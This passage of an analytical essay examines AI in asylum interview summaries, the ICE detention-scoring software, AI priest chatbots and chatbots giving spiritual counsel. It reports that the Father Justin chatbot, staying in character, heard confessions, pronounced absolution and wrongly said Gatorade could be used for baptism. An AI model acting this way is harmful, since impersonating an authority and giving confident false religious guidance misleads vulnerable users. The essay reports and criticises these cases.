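A newer model than GPT-4o might well have linked page 41 to page 9, and better models should make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a summary would still require a judgment about what matters. Whether to mention her fear of the interpreter depends on how far one thinks it excuses her silence, and that is part of judging whether to believe her.

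### The Home Office and its critics

The Home Office maintains that caseworkers, not the tools, decide claims. In a second answer titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) told Parliament that nobody can use the summary tool to decide a claim, and that decision-makers must first read all the evidence and case notes specific to the claimant. Quality checks assess whether they have considered every document submitted in support of a claim. If the caseworker handling the Ethiopian woman's claim follows this rule, they will read page 41 and the omission will do little harm.

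Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers are not required to check what the AI wrote against the original. This is compatible with Norris's answer, since a person can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with a summary. But a caseworker who reads the summary before the transcript already thinks the woman has a weak excuse for her silence, and may skim page 41 as more of the same.

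Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes cited by ministers would otherwise have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes slightly too far, because people read a long document faster if they already know the outline, and some of the 23 minutes may come from that. But the pilot recorded only how long caseworkers took, which does not show whether they read faster or skipped pages. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages they open.

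The strongest legal criticism came in March 2026, in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They argue that because a decision-maker must consider all the material facts, a decision may be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary rather than the interview and the summary left out something relevant. If the summary is wrong, the decision may be based on a material error of fact. They add that human rights law requires a rigorous assessment because many applicants are fleeing torture.

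Unlike these arguments, the barristers' argument about fairness does not depend on what caseworkers read. They think applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and to receive the summaries, and that not telling them is likely to be unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes their reason, that the applicant is "well-placed to correct" a summary of her own words. In August a minister confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell applicants about the AI. The opinion is not a court ruling, and the group that commissioned it campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but this part of its reasoning is persuasive regardless.

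Outsiders can check little of this. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, the model's instructions for what to put in a summary. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information in the UK, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could also withhold material about the pilots. The prompt matters more than most technical details because an instruction to "list inconsistencies" would produce a very different summary from one to "list inconsistencies and the applicant's explanations".

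Tuckett sent his inspection report to the Home Secretary in March 2026, before the summaries went live, and published it in June. It has one paragraph on AI, and none of its three recommendations concerns the tools. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and ask the inspectorate to investigate.

### Whether the caseworker has judged her account

Judging someone's account means forming a view of what she said, including her answers to doubts about it. A caseworker who refuses the Ethiopian woman on the summary alone has therefore judged a shorter account, which she never gave and could not correct, instead of her own. This would be true even if she had invented the detention, because he would have reached the right result without considering her answer.

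People in authority routinely decide from summaries and are still considered to have made the decision, but they have safeguards that an initial asylum decision lacks. A minister who relies on a civil servant's two-page brief can ask the civil servant, who has read the file, what he left out. A judge who relies on one side's summary also has the other side's lawyer to point out the gaps. In an initial asylum decision, the model cannot be held accountable for what it omits, and the applicant does not know that there is a summary. If she appeals, a tribunal can hear her again, but her lawyer will see only the refusal letter and may never learn why the caseworker ignored page 41.

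A caseworker who conducted the interview himself is in a much better position, because he heard the woman explain about the interpreter and needs the summary only as a reminder. Nearly three-quarters of the caseworkers in Tuckett's survey said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviews an applicant also decides her claim. This counts strongly in the Home Office's favour, but only if he decides soon after the interview, while he still remembers it. The wait has been growing, and caseworkers who leave typically do so after about 11 months, so some claims will pass to people who never met the applicant.

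For those people the answer is yes only if they read the transcript, preferably before the summary. They can then use the summary to organise what they know, as the judge who works out her own reasons can use AI to polish the wording. This would save them less time than promised in the pilot, but perhaps still some, since the summary could help them find passages in the transcript again when they write the decision.

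Page references, which caseworkers asked for, would help them check what a summary includes but would not reveal what it leaves out. They would not have helped the Ethiopian woman, because a reference beside "asked to be brief" would have led the caseworker to page 9, which would have confirmed it. The applicant is the person most likely to notice an omission. If the Home Office had sent the woman the summary in her own language, with a week to reply, she could have pointed out in one sentence that the interpreter had known her husband's family.

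This would require paying for translation, and many applicants would need a lawyer's help to see which omissions matter. The Home Office could limit the cost by doing it only before a refusal, but then nobody would check the summaries behind approvals, where applicants have no reason to complain. Approvals can go wrong too. When a Home Office team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum in 2025, it found that 37 did not contain enough evidence to support a decision.

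## Software that recommends immigration detention in the United States

In 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, began using the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) across the country. This software went further than the Home Office's summaries by recommending whether to detain a person while the immigration courts considered their case. Evans and Koulish, two law and politics scholars, obtained its scoring rules by suing the government. In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), they estimate that the RCA guided between 350,000 and 450,000 decisions a year.

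The Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention as a way to stop people from absconding or endangering others, not as a punishment, so the decision to detain someone should depend on predicting those risks, as at a bail hearing. The moral judgment is about how much risk justifies locking up someone who is not serving a sentence. Congress has made detention mandatory for some groups, such as people with certain convictions, whatever their risk. ICE's regulations require officers to consider most other people's cases individually.

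### From interview to recommendation

An ICE officer ran the RCA soon after an arrest. The officer first asked about illness, pregnancy, dependent children and other vulnerabilities, and the software checked whether the law required detention. The software then added up one set of points for danger to the public and another for flight risk.

The danger points came mainly from criminal records. In the first version, a recent conviction for a minor offence scored 2 and one for murder scored 7. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence also scored 7, even without a conviction. But the RCA counted drunk driving and domestic violence as minor offences when it calculated how secure a facility the same person needed. Evans and Koulish conclude that the designers gave these offences extra weight because they were enforcement priorities, not because they showed that someone was dangerous.

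To score flight risk, the software added points for signs that a person might abscond, such as 5 points for a final deportation order with no appeal pending. It subtracted points for ties to the community, such as 2 for a spouse or child with US citizenship and 1 for having a lawyer.

The software converted each total into a low, medium or high rating. The first version recommended release for people rated low for both danger and flight risk, and detention with the option of bond (a deposit that lets a detainee go free) for people rated high for either. It left all other cases to a supervisor. It suggested a bond of $1,000 for each point across the two scores, so 12 points for danger and 2 for flight risk came to $14,000.

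The officer recorded whether they agreed, and a supervisor made the final decision. Supervisors had to explain themselves only if they departed from a recommendation. They could look up the details behind the ratings but did not have to.

### ICE changes the scores to suit its officers

According to Koulish and Calvo's *The Human Factor* (2019), the Obama administration hoped the RCA would nudge officers towards leniency. Early results, which Evans and Koulish found in an ICE briefing from February 2013, were not encouraging. These results include people whose detention was mandatory.

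| | RCA recommended | Supervisors decided |
|---|---|---|
| Detention without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detention with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release under supervision | 0.8% | 10% |
| Left to the supervisor | 20% | – |

Supervisors overrode 25% of recommendations, often because of local policy. Some field offices detained everyone with a drunk-driving arrest, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

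ICE responded by changing the software. A memo about the January 2014 revision said it would "strengthen alignment" with ICE's priorities and with the decisions officers were already making, and would reduce overrides. Among other changes, ICE lowered the number of points needed to rate someone a medium or high danger. Evans and Koulish found no evidence that people with low ratings had gone on to commit crimes. Boing Boing (2018) reports that supervisors overrode nearly 22% of recommendations in the first year and 7.6% after the 2014 changes. Because ICE had altered the tool to agree with its staff, the drop is not good evidence that they had come to trust it. Experienced officers may know things that a formula leaves out, but ICE never checked whether their decisions predicted risk better than the software did.

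In February 2015 ICE revised the RCA again to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities, which included recent arrivals. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to a person's flight-risk score, and 9 were enough for a high rating. ICE dropped many of the earlier signs of flight risk, including a history of absconding, and the software stopped recommending bond for anyone.

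An invented case shows the effect of these revisions. Police stop a man for driving without a licence and hand him over to ICE. He has one conviction for the same offence, from two years before. He has valid identification and has lived for years at the same address with his daughter, a US citizen.

| Version of the RCA | Danger | Flight risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Low (4 points) | Low | Release |
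| 2014 | Medium (4 points) | Low | Left to the supervisor |
| 2015, if he arrived in 2009 | Low (0 points) | Low | Release |
| 2015, if he arrived in March 2014 | Low (0 points) | High | Left to the supervisor |

His conduct is the same in every row. The 2015 version was fairer to him in one respect, because it no longer counted ordinary traffic offences as a danger to the public. But the high flight rating in the last row reflects an enforcement priority rather than a prediction that he would flee, and the supervisor's screen would not have shown the difference.

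### The end of the release recommendation

In January 2017 President Trump ordered an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing immigrants while their cases were pending. On 5 June 2017 ICE altered the RCA so that it could no longer recommend release for anyone. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, later said it had made the change to align ICE's procedures with the order, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The public learned of the change from a Reuters investigation in June 2018.

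The RCA could still refer a case to a supervisor, but ICE made it do so two-thirds less often. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that the RCA then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. To isolate the effect, he looked for a sudden shift in decisions around 5 June. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. ICE changed the flight scores at the same time, and Hausman could not tell how much each change contributed to the fall.

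The New York figures cover a longer period and include only people whose detention was not mandatory. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) analysed records from ICE's New York office that the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had obtained.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all decisions nationwide | About 10% (just before 5 June 2017) | About 5% (just after) |
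| Released without bond, New York | 26% (2014) | 1.5% (2018) |
| Released, low on both ratings, New York | 50–70% (before February 2015) | Under 5% (after June 2017) |

The 2017 change accounts for only part of the steeper fall in New York. The 2015 revision had already cut the release rate for people with two low ratings to between 30% and 40%, and officers in New York became harsher before the 2017 change. They overrode the RCA in about 15% of the cases it rated low for danger in February 2017, and in almost 40% in May. The share dropped in June, when the new version stopped recommending release. For these officers, the change mostly meant that they no longer had to override the software and explain why in writing. Hausman's results suggest that elsewhere the software itself changed decisions.

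Before June 2017, Hausman found, ICE officers overrode well over half of the software's recommendations to release and virtually none of its recommendations to detain. Virginia's judges, by comparison, rejected 57% of recommendations to divert an offender from prison and 27% of recommendations against diversion. After the June 2017 change, ICE officers rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often, and Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

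Hausman suggests this may be because ICE officers answer to their superiors and judges do not. Koulish and Calvo offer another explanation, that officers fear the outcry if someone they release commits a crime. Few people would hear about a harmless man whom ICE detained unnecessarily.

### Velesaca v. Decker

In February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a group of public defenders, sued ICE's New York office, alleging that it had a secret policy of detaining almost everyone. One plaintiff, Abraham Uzategui, was a Peruvian who lived in New York with his wife and daughters and had injured his neck and shoulder as a delivery worker. ICE arrested him on 18 February and refused bond. He first saw an immigration judge two weeks later, who gave him until 9 April to prepare a bond application with a lawyer.

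Lawyers for the detainees claimed that immigration judges released about 40% of the people who got a bond hearing. The Intercept (2020) reported that the New York office had departed from the RCA's recommendation in less than 1% of cases since 2017. The two figures are not directly comparable, because not every detainee asks for a hearing, but they suggest that many detainees would have gone free sooner if someone had considered their cases properly at the start. The judge refused bond to the other named plaintiff, Jose Velesaca, at his hearing, but he was still entitled to an individual decision from ICE, even if it would have gone against him.

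In *Velesaca v. Decker* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2020), the government denied that the policy existed as the plaintiffs described it. It argued that officers were using their discretion in each case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. On 31 March, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office to stop following the policy and return to individual assessments. The plaintiffs later told the court that ICE had refused to stop using the altered tool, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. The case ended in a March 2022 settlement that, according to PoliticsNY's *Bronx Defenders Secure Settlement with ICE to End Its Secret Practice* (2022), secured a fair release assessment for everyone the office arrested.

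### A policy that looked like individual decisions

If ICE had instead sent its officers a memo telling them to stop releasing people, every officer would have known that they were carrying out a policy, and a detainee's lawyer could have put the memo before a judge. Changing the software achieved much the same result, but each detainee's file still recorded an interview, two risk ratings, an officer's opinion and a supervisor's decision, so it looked as if two people had considered whether the detainee needed to be held. In many cases the officer may only have agreed with the recommendation and the supervisor with the officer, while the officials who had stopped the software from recommending release knew nothing about the detainee.

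The 2015 change was more misleading to officers than the 2017 one. After 2017, an officer who saw two low ratings beside a recommendation to detain could tell that the recommendation did not follow from the risk. In 2015, an officer who saw a high flight-risk rating had less reason to suspect that it reflected only the date the person arrived.

Detainees had even less chance of noticing, because ICE did not show the assessment to them, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions. This secrecy also hid mistakes. Evans and Koulish found that the software treated violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not listed it as one. They think the error may have affected thousands of people, who would have been wrongly told in their paperwork that they could not ask a judge for bond.

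There is a reasonable defence of what ICE did. An elected president has a better claim to decide how strict detention policy should be than software designers or the heads of 24 field offices with different customs. ICE officers are not judges and have no right to ignore a lawful policy. The president had announced the aim publicly, and officers could still override the RCA.

This justifies many of the settings, such as the weight given to drunk driving, but not one that ruled out release in advance, because the regulations required a case-by-case decision. The government could have openly proposed a different rule and defended it in court. Instead, it made the change without announcing it and later told a court that officers were deciding each case for themselves. Hausman suggests that governments should make policy changes in software as openly as any others. That would have exposed the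 change much sooner, but a setting that never recommended release would still have conflicted with the duty to consider each person, even if it had been published.

Officers could release someone against the RCA's recommendation, but they had to give reasons for disagreeing and then persuade a supervisor, while agreeing to detention required no explanation. ICE still released about one person in twenty, so officers who never tried cannot put all the blame on the software.

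### Detention policy since 2025

In March 2025 the *Velesaca* lawyers told the court that the New York office was again detaining almost everyone. They said the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8% (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect*, 2025).

It is unclear whether ICE still uses the RCA or has replaced it with a newer scoring system. Either system would matter less under the current policy, because the administration now claims that detention is mandatory for a much larger group of immigrants. The first version of the RCA recommended detention without bond for people facing deportation on charges that made detention mandatory, however low their risk. If the administration is right about the law, ICE does not need to adjust a score to detain this larger group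 without bond.

Unlike the 2017 setting, mandatory detention rests on a legal claim that ICE has to defend in public. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reported in September that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy and that the Supreme Court might soon decide the matter. ICE was holding 65,765 people on 11 July 2026, according to Evident Media's *ICE Detention Database*, and 70.6% of them had no criminal conviction. Some of those without convictions may have faced charges or been likely to abscond, but under mandatory detention ICE does not have to assess whether each person poses a risk.

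## AI priests and confession

In the courts and immigration offices described so far, an official stood between the software and the person it affected, and could at least in theory have decided otherwise. Two Catholic projects in 2024 had no such official. In one, people talked directly to a chatbot that looked like a priest, and in the other, to a computer-generated Jesus in a confessional. Neither project's makers meant to offer confession, but the chatbot gave people absolution.

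### Father Justin

Catholic Answers, a nonprofit in San Diego, explains and defends Catholic teaching. Its website gets more than two million visits a month, and its staff cannot answer all the questions people send. On 23 April 2024, according to OSV News, it launched an app in which an animated priest, Father Justin, answered questions about the faith. Jon Sorensen, the chief operating officer of Catholic Answers, says in The Pillar's *I just have to take my lumps* that the project cost about $10,000 on top of staff time, and that thousands of people tested the app over six months. In its launch announcement, quoted in the Catholic Herald (2026), Catholic Answers said the character was "not a substitute for human interaction with a priest".

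When The Pillar's interviewer asked Father Justin to hear a confession, the chatbot did so and gave a penance and absolution. Religion Unplugged's *What Happens When An AI Avatar Is Given A Priest’s Collar?* quotes the chatbot's reply to another user, who had confessed to anger about chatbots in inappropriate places. It told him to pray the Our Father three times, then said "I absolve you of your sins", in the name of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. The chatbot also told The Pillar that a parent could baptise a baby with the sports drink Gatorade in an emergency.

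Father Justin also had a biography, with 25 years as a priest and a home diocese of Assisi. Sorensen explained that a detailed backstory helps keep a character from straying. Here the backstory probably made things worse, because a model that stays in character as a parish priest will hear a confession when asked.

The character remained a priest for about a day. On 24 April, *Just “Justin” for Now* (Check, 2024) announced that he would be plain Justin until the staff had designed a layman to replace him. Christopher Check, the organisation's president, wrote that they had chosen a priest "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority" and "didn't anticipate" anyone seeking absolution from a computer graphic. He told OSV News that they were "no less resolved" to use the technology. In *Electric Priest*, The Lamp's later first-hand account of using the app, Justin wore a blue blazer, denied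 being a priest and declined to give a blessing.

Many of the people who asked for absolution were trying to get the chatbot to make a mistake. But the magazine America published an account by a writer who had struggled with confession since a bad experience as a teenager, and who was ashamed and lied to Father Justin about how long it had been since their last confession. The writer knew that Father Justin was a computer, but someone with the same history who believed the absolution was valid might have put off seeing a priest for even longer.

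### An AI Jesus in Lucerne

Four months later, St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, opened an art installation called "Deus in Machina", or "God in the machine". The Immersive Realities Research Lab at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts built it with the chapel. The lab's *Deus in machina* gives the installation's dates as 23 August to 20 October 2024.

*Deus in Machina*, by Haslbauer, Reichherzer and colleagues, describes an AI Jesus in a confessional. When a visitor entered, bells rang and a long-haired, bearded Jesus appeared on a screen behind the lattice, where the priest would normally sit. After a data protection notice, the visitor pressed a button to consent and began to speak. The software transcribed the speech, looked up related Bible verses and sent both to GPT-4o, the model the Home Office uses for its interview summaries. After a set number of exchanges,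 the model ended the conversation with a prayer and blessing, and the screen went dark.

The project recorded about 900 conversations. ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine* reports that visitors asked about love, loneliness, war, the afterlife and sexual abuse in the Church, and that most were between 40 and 70. Nearly 300 filled in a questionnaire. According to stol.it's *Mit dem KI-Jesus im Beichtstuhl*, 60% of them felt religiously or spiritually stimulated. heise's *Art experiment* makes the stronger claim that two-thirds had a spiritual experience. Both figures are little evidence about the other visitors, because people who were moved may have been more willing to stay and answer questions.

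A journalist who tried the installation for Swissinfo's *Revelation or cliché?* found the answers empathetic and smart, but at times trite and repetitive. Marco Schmid, the chapel theologian who led the project, responded to such complaints by saying that preachers are often bad too. Anna Puzio, a theologian who works on the ethics of technology and is open to AI in religion, raised a more serious objection, telling stol.it that the model drew on old religious texts without interpreting them for the present and so reproduced an outdated picture of women.

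Schmid has said repeatedly that the installation was not for confession, and in Livenet's *900 Menschen reden mit KI-Jesus in Luzerner Kirche* he corrects media reports that it was. Staff told visitors the same and asked them not to give personal details. The confusion is understandable, though. Schmid told Swissinfo that the team had used the confessional for practical reasons, but he and Haslbauer wrote in their paper that the team chose it for "maximum impact".

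The prompt that Haslbauer and colleagues published would not have stopped the model from giving absolution. It begins by telling the model that it is Jesus Christ, instructs it to "follow the people's requests", and contains no rule about confession. Haslbauer told reporters that the team had used no specific safeguards because GPT-4o handled controversial topics fairly well. If a visitor had asked for forgiveness, the main protection would have been what the staff had said outside the booth. The researchers have not finished analysing the transcripts, which should show whether anyone asked.

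### Why the right words are not enough

A better model would have avoided only one of Father Justin's two best-known mistakes, its answer that Gatorade could be used for baptism. Under canon 849, which appears in the Archdiocese of Cincinnati's *Selections from the Code of Canon Law*, a baptism is valid only with "true water". Father Justin also gave absolution in almost exactly the words a priest uses, but no improvement in the model would have made the absolution valid.

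Under canon 965 of the Vatican's code, only a priest can absolve. According to the Catechism, this is because Christ entrusted this ministry to his apostles, and bishops and priests hold the power to forgive sins through ordination. A columnist objected in The Record's *Between Amens* that Check's wish to convey "knowledge and authority" conflated the two, which the Church keeps separate. A theologian who is not ordained cannot absolve anyone, though he or she may know far more about sin and forgiveness than the local priest.

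Other canons confirm that the validity of absolution does not depend on the quality of the priest's advice. A priest cannot validly absolve his own partner in a sexual sin unless that person is in danger of death, but a priest who has lost his permission to hear confessions can still absolve someone who is dying. Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, California, says in ChurchLeaders' *Silicon Valley Bishop, Two Catholic AI Experts Weigh in on AI Evangelization* that people must also celebrate the sacraments in person.

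Baptism is much less restricted. In an emergency, the Catechism allows anyone to baptise, even someone who is not a Christian, as long as they intend to do what the Church does. Faith magazine's *What is necessary for a valid baptism?* adds that the person who says the words must also pour the water. Suppose a father in a hospital has a newborn who may not live. He can read the formula from his phone and say it himself as he pours, but if the phone recites it for him, the baptism is invalid. The phone's instructions must also be correct, because a baptism with Gatorade instead of water would be invalid too.

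### Passing sentence

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some statements, such as those that name a ship or make a bet, perform an act instead of describing one. They often fail if the wrong person makes them. For example, a stranger who smashes a bottle against a ship's bow and announces a name has not named the ship.

Passing sentence is an act of this kind. A law student in the public gallery may conclude that the 22-year-old burglar deserves 18 months, and may have thought about it harder than the judge, but she cannot send anyone to prison by saying so. Justice Sheehan relied on a similar idea when he annulled the Quebec arbitrator's award.

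The comparison between sentencing and absolution fails because their authority comes from different sources. Legislatures decide who may pass sentence. They have given that power to lay magistrates and, in some places, to juries, and they could in principle give it to a program. The Catholic Church teaches that its power to absolve comes from Christ through ordination, so it can decide which priests may use that power but cannot give it to a machine. A Catholic who accepts this needs no further argument against an AI confessor, but someone who opposes an AI judge does, because "only a judge can pass sentence" describes current law without giving a reason to keep it.

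Canon 965 also gives confession only limited protection against automation. Suppose a priest hears a man confess to stealing from his employer, asks a chatbot for a suitable penance, then reads it out and absolves him. The absolution would presumably be valid, much as a ruling written by a machine may still be a judicial act once a judge has issued it. But other canons present obstacles. One requires the confessor to fit the penance to the sins and the penitent's condition, which is a moral judgment. Another forbids him to betray the penitent "in any manner", and typing the confession into a company's chatbot could well do that.

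### Before confession, and without it

Catholics must confess all their grave sins "in kind and number" after a diligent examination of conscience. Printed lists of questions have long helped people with this examination. A chatbot could ask the same questions and explain the procedure to someone who has not been for 20 years. Canon 965 does not forbid either use. Schmid suggested in NPR's *Catholic church in Switzerland finds an opportunity for a spirited debate* (2024) that talking to a machine might be a first step for people too ashamed to begin with a priest. This seems plausible, though the published results from Lucerne do not show whether anyone went on to speak to a priest.

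Catholic institutions have been fairly relaxed about software that supplies information. Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* describes a forum at the Pontifical Oriental Institute in Rome on using AI to spread the faith, where Father Michael Baggot recalled how much online resources had helped him before his conversion. But using a chatbot to prepare for confession soon goes beyond getting information. A woman who asks whether cutting off her brother was a grave sin wants a moral judgment. If the chatbot reassures her, she may never mention the matter to the priest, and he would have no chance to correct the answer.

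Part of confession also depends on the penitent alone. Canon 987 requires penitents to reject their sins and intend to change. A program could write a man a more complete confession than he would have written himself, but he would still have to be sorry.

None of this binds Protestants, most of whom do not regard confession as a sacrament or think that forgiveness requires a priest. Martin Luther valued private confession but held that any Christian could assure another of God's forgiveness. Protestant churches have tried machines in several roles. A chatbot led a service at a church congress in Nuremberg in 2023, heise reports, and the Protestant church in the Rhineland offered an AI Luther for Reformation Day that year. The University of Zurich's *Religiöse Chatbots boomen* describes a robot called BlessU-2, which blessed visitors in Zurich in 2022 at the push of a button.

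A Protestant who thinks a machine should not tell people that God forgives them therefore needs a reason other than that the machine is not ordained. The most obvious reason is that anyone who tells people this should believe it. That argument depends on whether a machine can believe anything. Canon lawyers can rule out an AI confessor without settling that question.

### Homilies

Pope Leo XIV gave a similar reason when he spoke about preaching. On 19 February 2026 he answered questions from priests of the Diocese of Rome in private, according to Mancini (2026) in *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies*. In *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Leo XIV (2026) invited them to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". He warned that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without exercise. According to Catholic Review's *Pope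 Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies*, he also said that giving a true homily means sharing faith, and that AI can never do this.

Three months later, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. In the passage that LaPresse (2026) quotes, Leo writes that no machine can replace humanity "in its splendour", a much broader claim than one about confession or sermons. The day after signing the letter, he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, so more specific guidance may follow.

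His remark about homilies was advice. Canon law reserves the homily at Mass to a priest or deacon, but this rule doesn't cover who writes the text. A priest who reads out a chatbot's homily has still preached, and the Mass is still valid.

Augustine, the saint whose order Leo belongs to, made an old argument on the other side. He thought that a man who spoke well but could not compose a sermon could memorize and deliver someone else's, provided he deceived nobody. In the 16th century the Church of England issued books of homilies for its clergy to read aloud. If those priests were sharing their faith, a preacher can do so in someone else's words, as long as he believes them.

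The borrowed sermons Augustine discussed were written by people who presumably believed them too. When a chatbot writes the sermon, the priest may be the first believer to consider it, so it matters more that he thinks it through before preaching it. This is easy for a priest who already knows what he wants to tell a grieving family and asks only for help in saying it clearly. But if he asks on Saturday night for an eight-minute sermon on the prodigal son, he may promise the congregation something about forgiveness that he has never thought about.

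## Chatbots as spiritual counsellors

People also take spiritual problems to chatbots that are not presented as priests. In September 2026 the National Catholic Reporter covered a new report on this habit. Barone (2026), *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance*, lists relationships, morality, grief, spirituality and the meaning of life among the subjects people now ask AI about, and notes that experts fear emotional dependency. The users described in DeRose (2026), *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, include a conservative Christian in Texas, a Jewish man from California and a person in Virginia who practises witchcraft.

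### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that one in ten did so. Among adults under 30, the figure was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reported 27% among adult internet users, but it counted a wider range of uses, including advice on important life decisions and role-playing a romantic conversation.

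Neither survey measures spiritual counsel separately. A poll by the company Barna came closer, with about a third of practising Christians saying they had asked AI for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the past month. That figure would cover both someone asking which gospel contains the Good Samaritan and someone asking whether God has forgiven her, so the share seeking counsel must be smaller.

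Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% of 1,514 US adults, and 44% of millennials, agreed that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. A person who trusts neither could also agree with that statement, so it is a poor measure of trust in chatbots. Asked more directly, 48% of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, compared with 12% of the Protestant pastors in a separate survey. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches.

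*Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) describes one family's reasons for consulting a chatbot. After a 27-year-old woman died in a car crash in Alaska, her mother in Chennai, India, got a meeting with a well-known guru. He told her that karma had caused the death and that she should use it to connect with her inner nature. Her sister, Kripa Vaidyanathan, called this cruel. The family turned to ChatGPT, which they found easier because it did not judge them. They have since found a compassionate guru, but his time is limited and the chatbot is always available.

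The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, published a poll on the same subject in October 2026. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that most of the adults polled who had taken a personal problem to AI said it had helped them more than friends or relatives had. People with unhelpful relatives may be the most likely to ask a chatbot, which could partly explain the result.

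### General chatbots, religious apps and tools for chaplains

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude may or may not mention religion when someone asks about grief. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes a study of when they should, by researchers from four American universities with religious roots (Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva). The researchers collected 11,250 ratings from 1,125 US adults on whether people expected religion to come up in answers to ethical and personal questions, and tested 27 models on 150 questions. They concluded that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. This is hard when the model has little information about the user. If a widow asks how to get through her first Christmas alone, a minister who has known her for years would know whether to offer a psalm or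 the address of a bereavement group.

*Millions turn to AI chatbots for spiritual guidance and confession* (Edwards, 2025) reported that Bible Chat had been downloaded over 30 million times and that such apps cost up to $70 a year. Some apps are based on a single teacher. The Indian guru Sadhguru has one that answers from a database of his teachings, and Deepak Chopra, a self-help author in California, offers a "Digital Deepak". The apps vary in quality. Cross And Faith returned a 404 error when a reporter asked it why God lets bad things happen to good people, according to Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth*. The app carries a notice that it exists to complement pastoral care, not replace it.

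Tools for chaplains have attracted less attention, although they raise the fewest difficulties. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) suggests that AI might advise care providers about their patients' spiritual traditions. Suppose a hospital calls a Methodist chaplain to a dying Hindu man. She asks a program what his family may want to do before and after the death, then asks the family. If the program was wrong, they can correct her. A grieving man who asks the same program the same question at home has nobody with him to correct the answer.

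### Robot preachers

Joshua Jackson, a psychologist then at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues tested whether people take religion as seriously when a machine preaches it. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023) reports three studies. At Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, the researchers surveyed 398 people who had heard a sermon from either a human priest or Mindar, a humanoid robot. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, they randomly assigned 239 people to hear the same sermon from either a priest or a robot called Pepper. In both places, people who heard the robot found the preacher less credible and donated less.

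In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Half believed a human preacher had written it, and half believed an AI program had. The second group found it less credible, partly because they thought a program was less able to think and feel. Jackson and his colleagues explain this with a theory of how religions spread, which holds that people adopt a belief more readily from someone who appears to hold it and shows this through sacrifices a robot cannot make, such as fasting or giving up marriage.

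The Singapore study provides stronger evidence than the other temple study because it used random assignment. But Pepper is a small plastic robot that recited a text, and the oddness of that may explain some of the effect. People also couldn't ask Pepper questions, which is most of what they do with a chatbot.

Later research seems at first to contradict Jackson's. In *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, Zheng et al. (2026) suggest that religious people might be open to moral advice from AI because religion may encourage humility, openness to wisdom and a readiness to see minds in things that are not human. Their collaborator David DeSteno (2026) summarised the results in the Washington Post, in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*. He reports that the more religious people were, the more likely they were to treat chatbots as moral authorities and the more often they asked chatbots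 for moral guidance, even after the researchers allowed for how often each person sought moral advice from anyone.

Both findings can be true. Jackson compared a machine with a priest before similar audiences, while Zheng compared more religious people with less religious ones, all of whom might still prefer a priest. The two activities also differ, because a congregation expects a preacher to show that he lives by what he preaches, while someone who asks at home whether she must forgive her brother may only want a good answer.

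### Comparisons with human counsellors

There is better evidence about therapists than about chaplains. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Hatch and colleagues showed 830 people replies to 18 short descriptions of couples in therapy. Thirteen therapists wrote some of the replies and ChatGPT wrote the rest. People could rarely tell which were which, and they generally rated ChatGPT's replies higher on the principles of good therapy.

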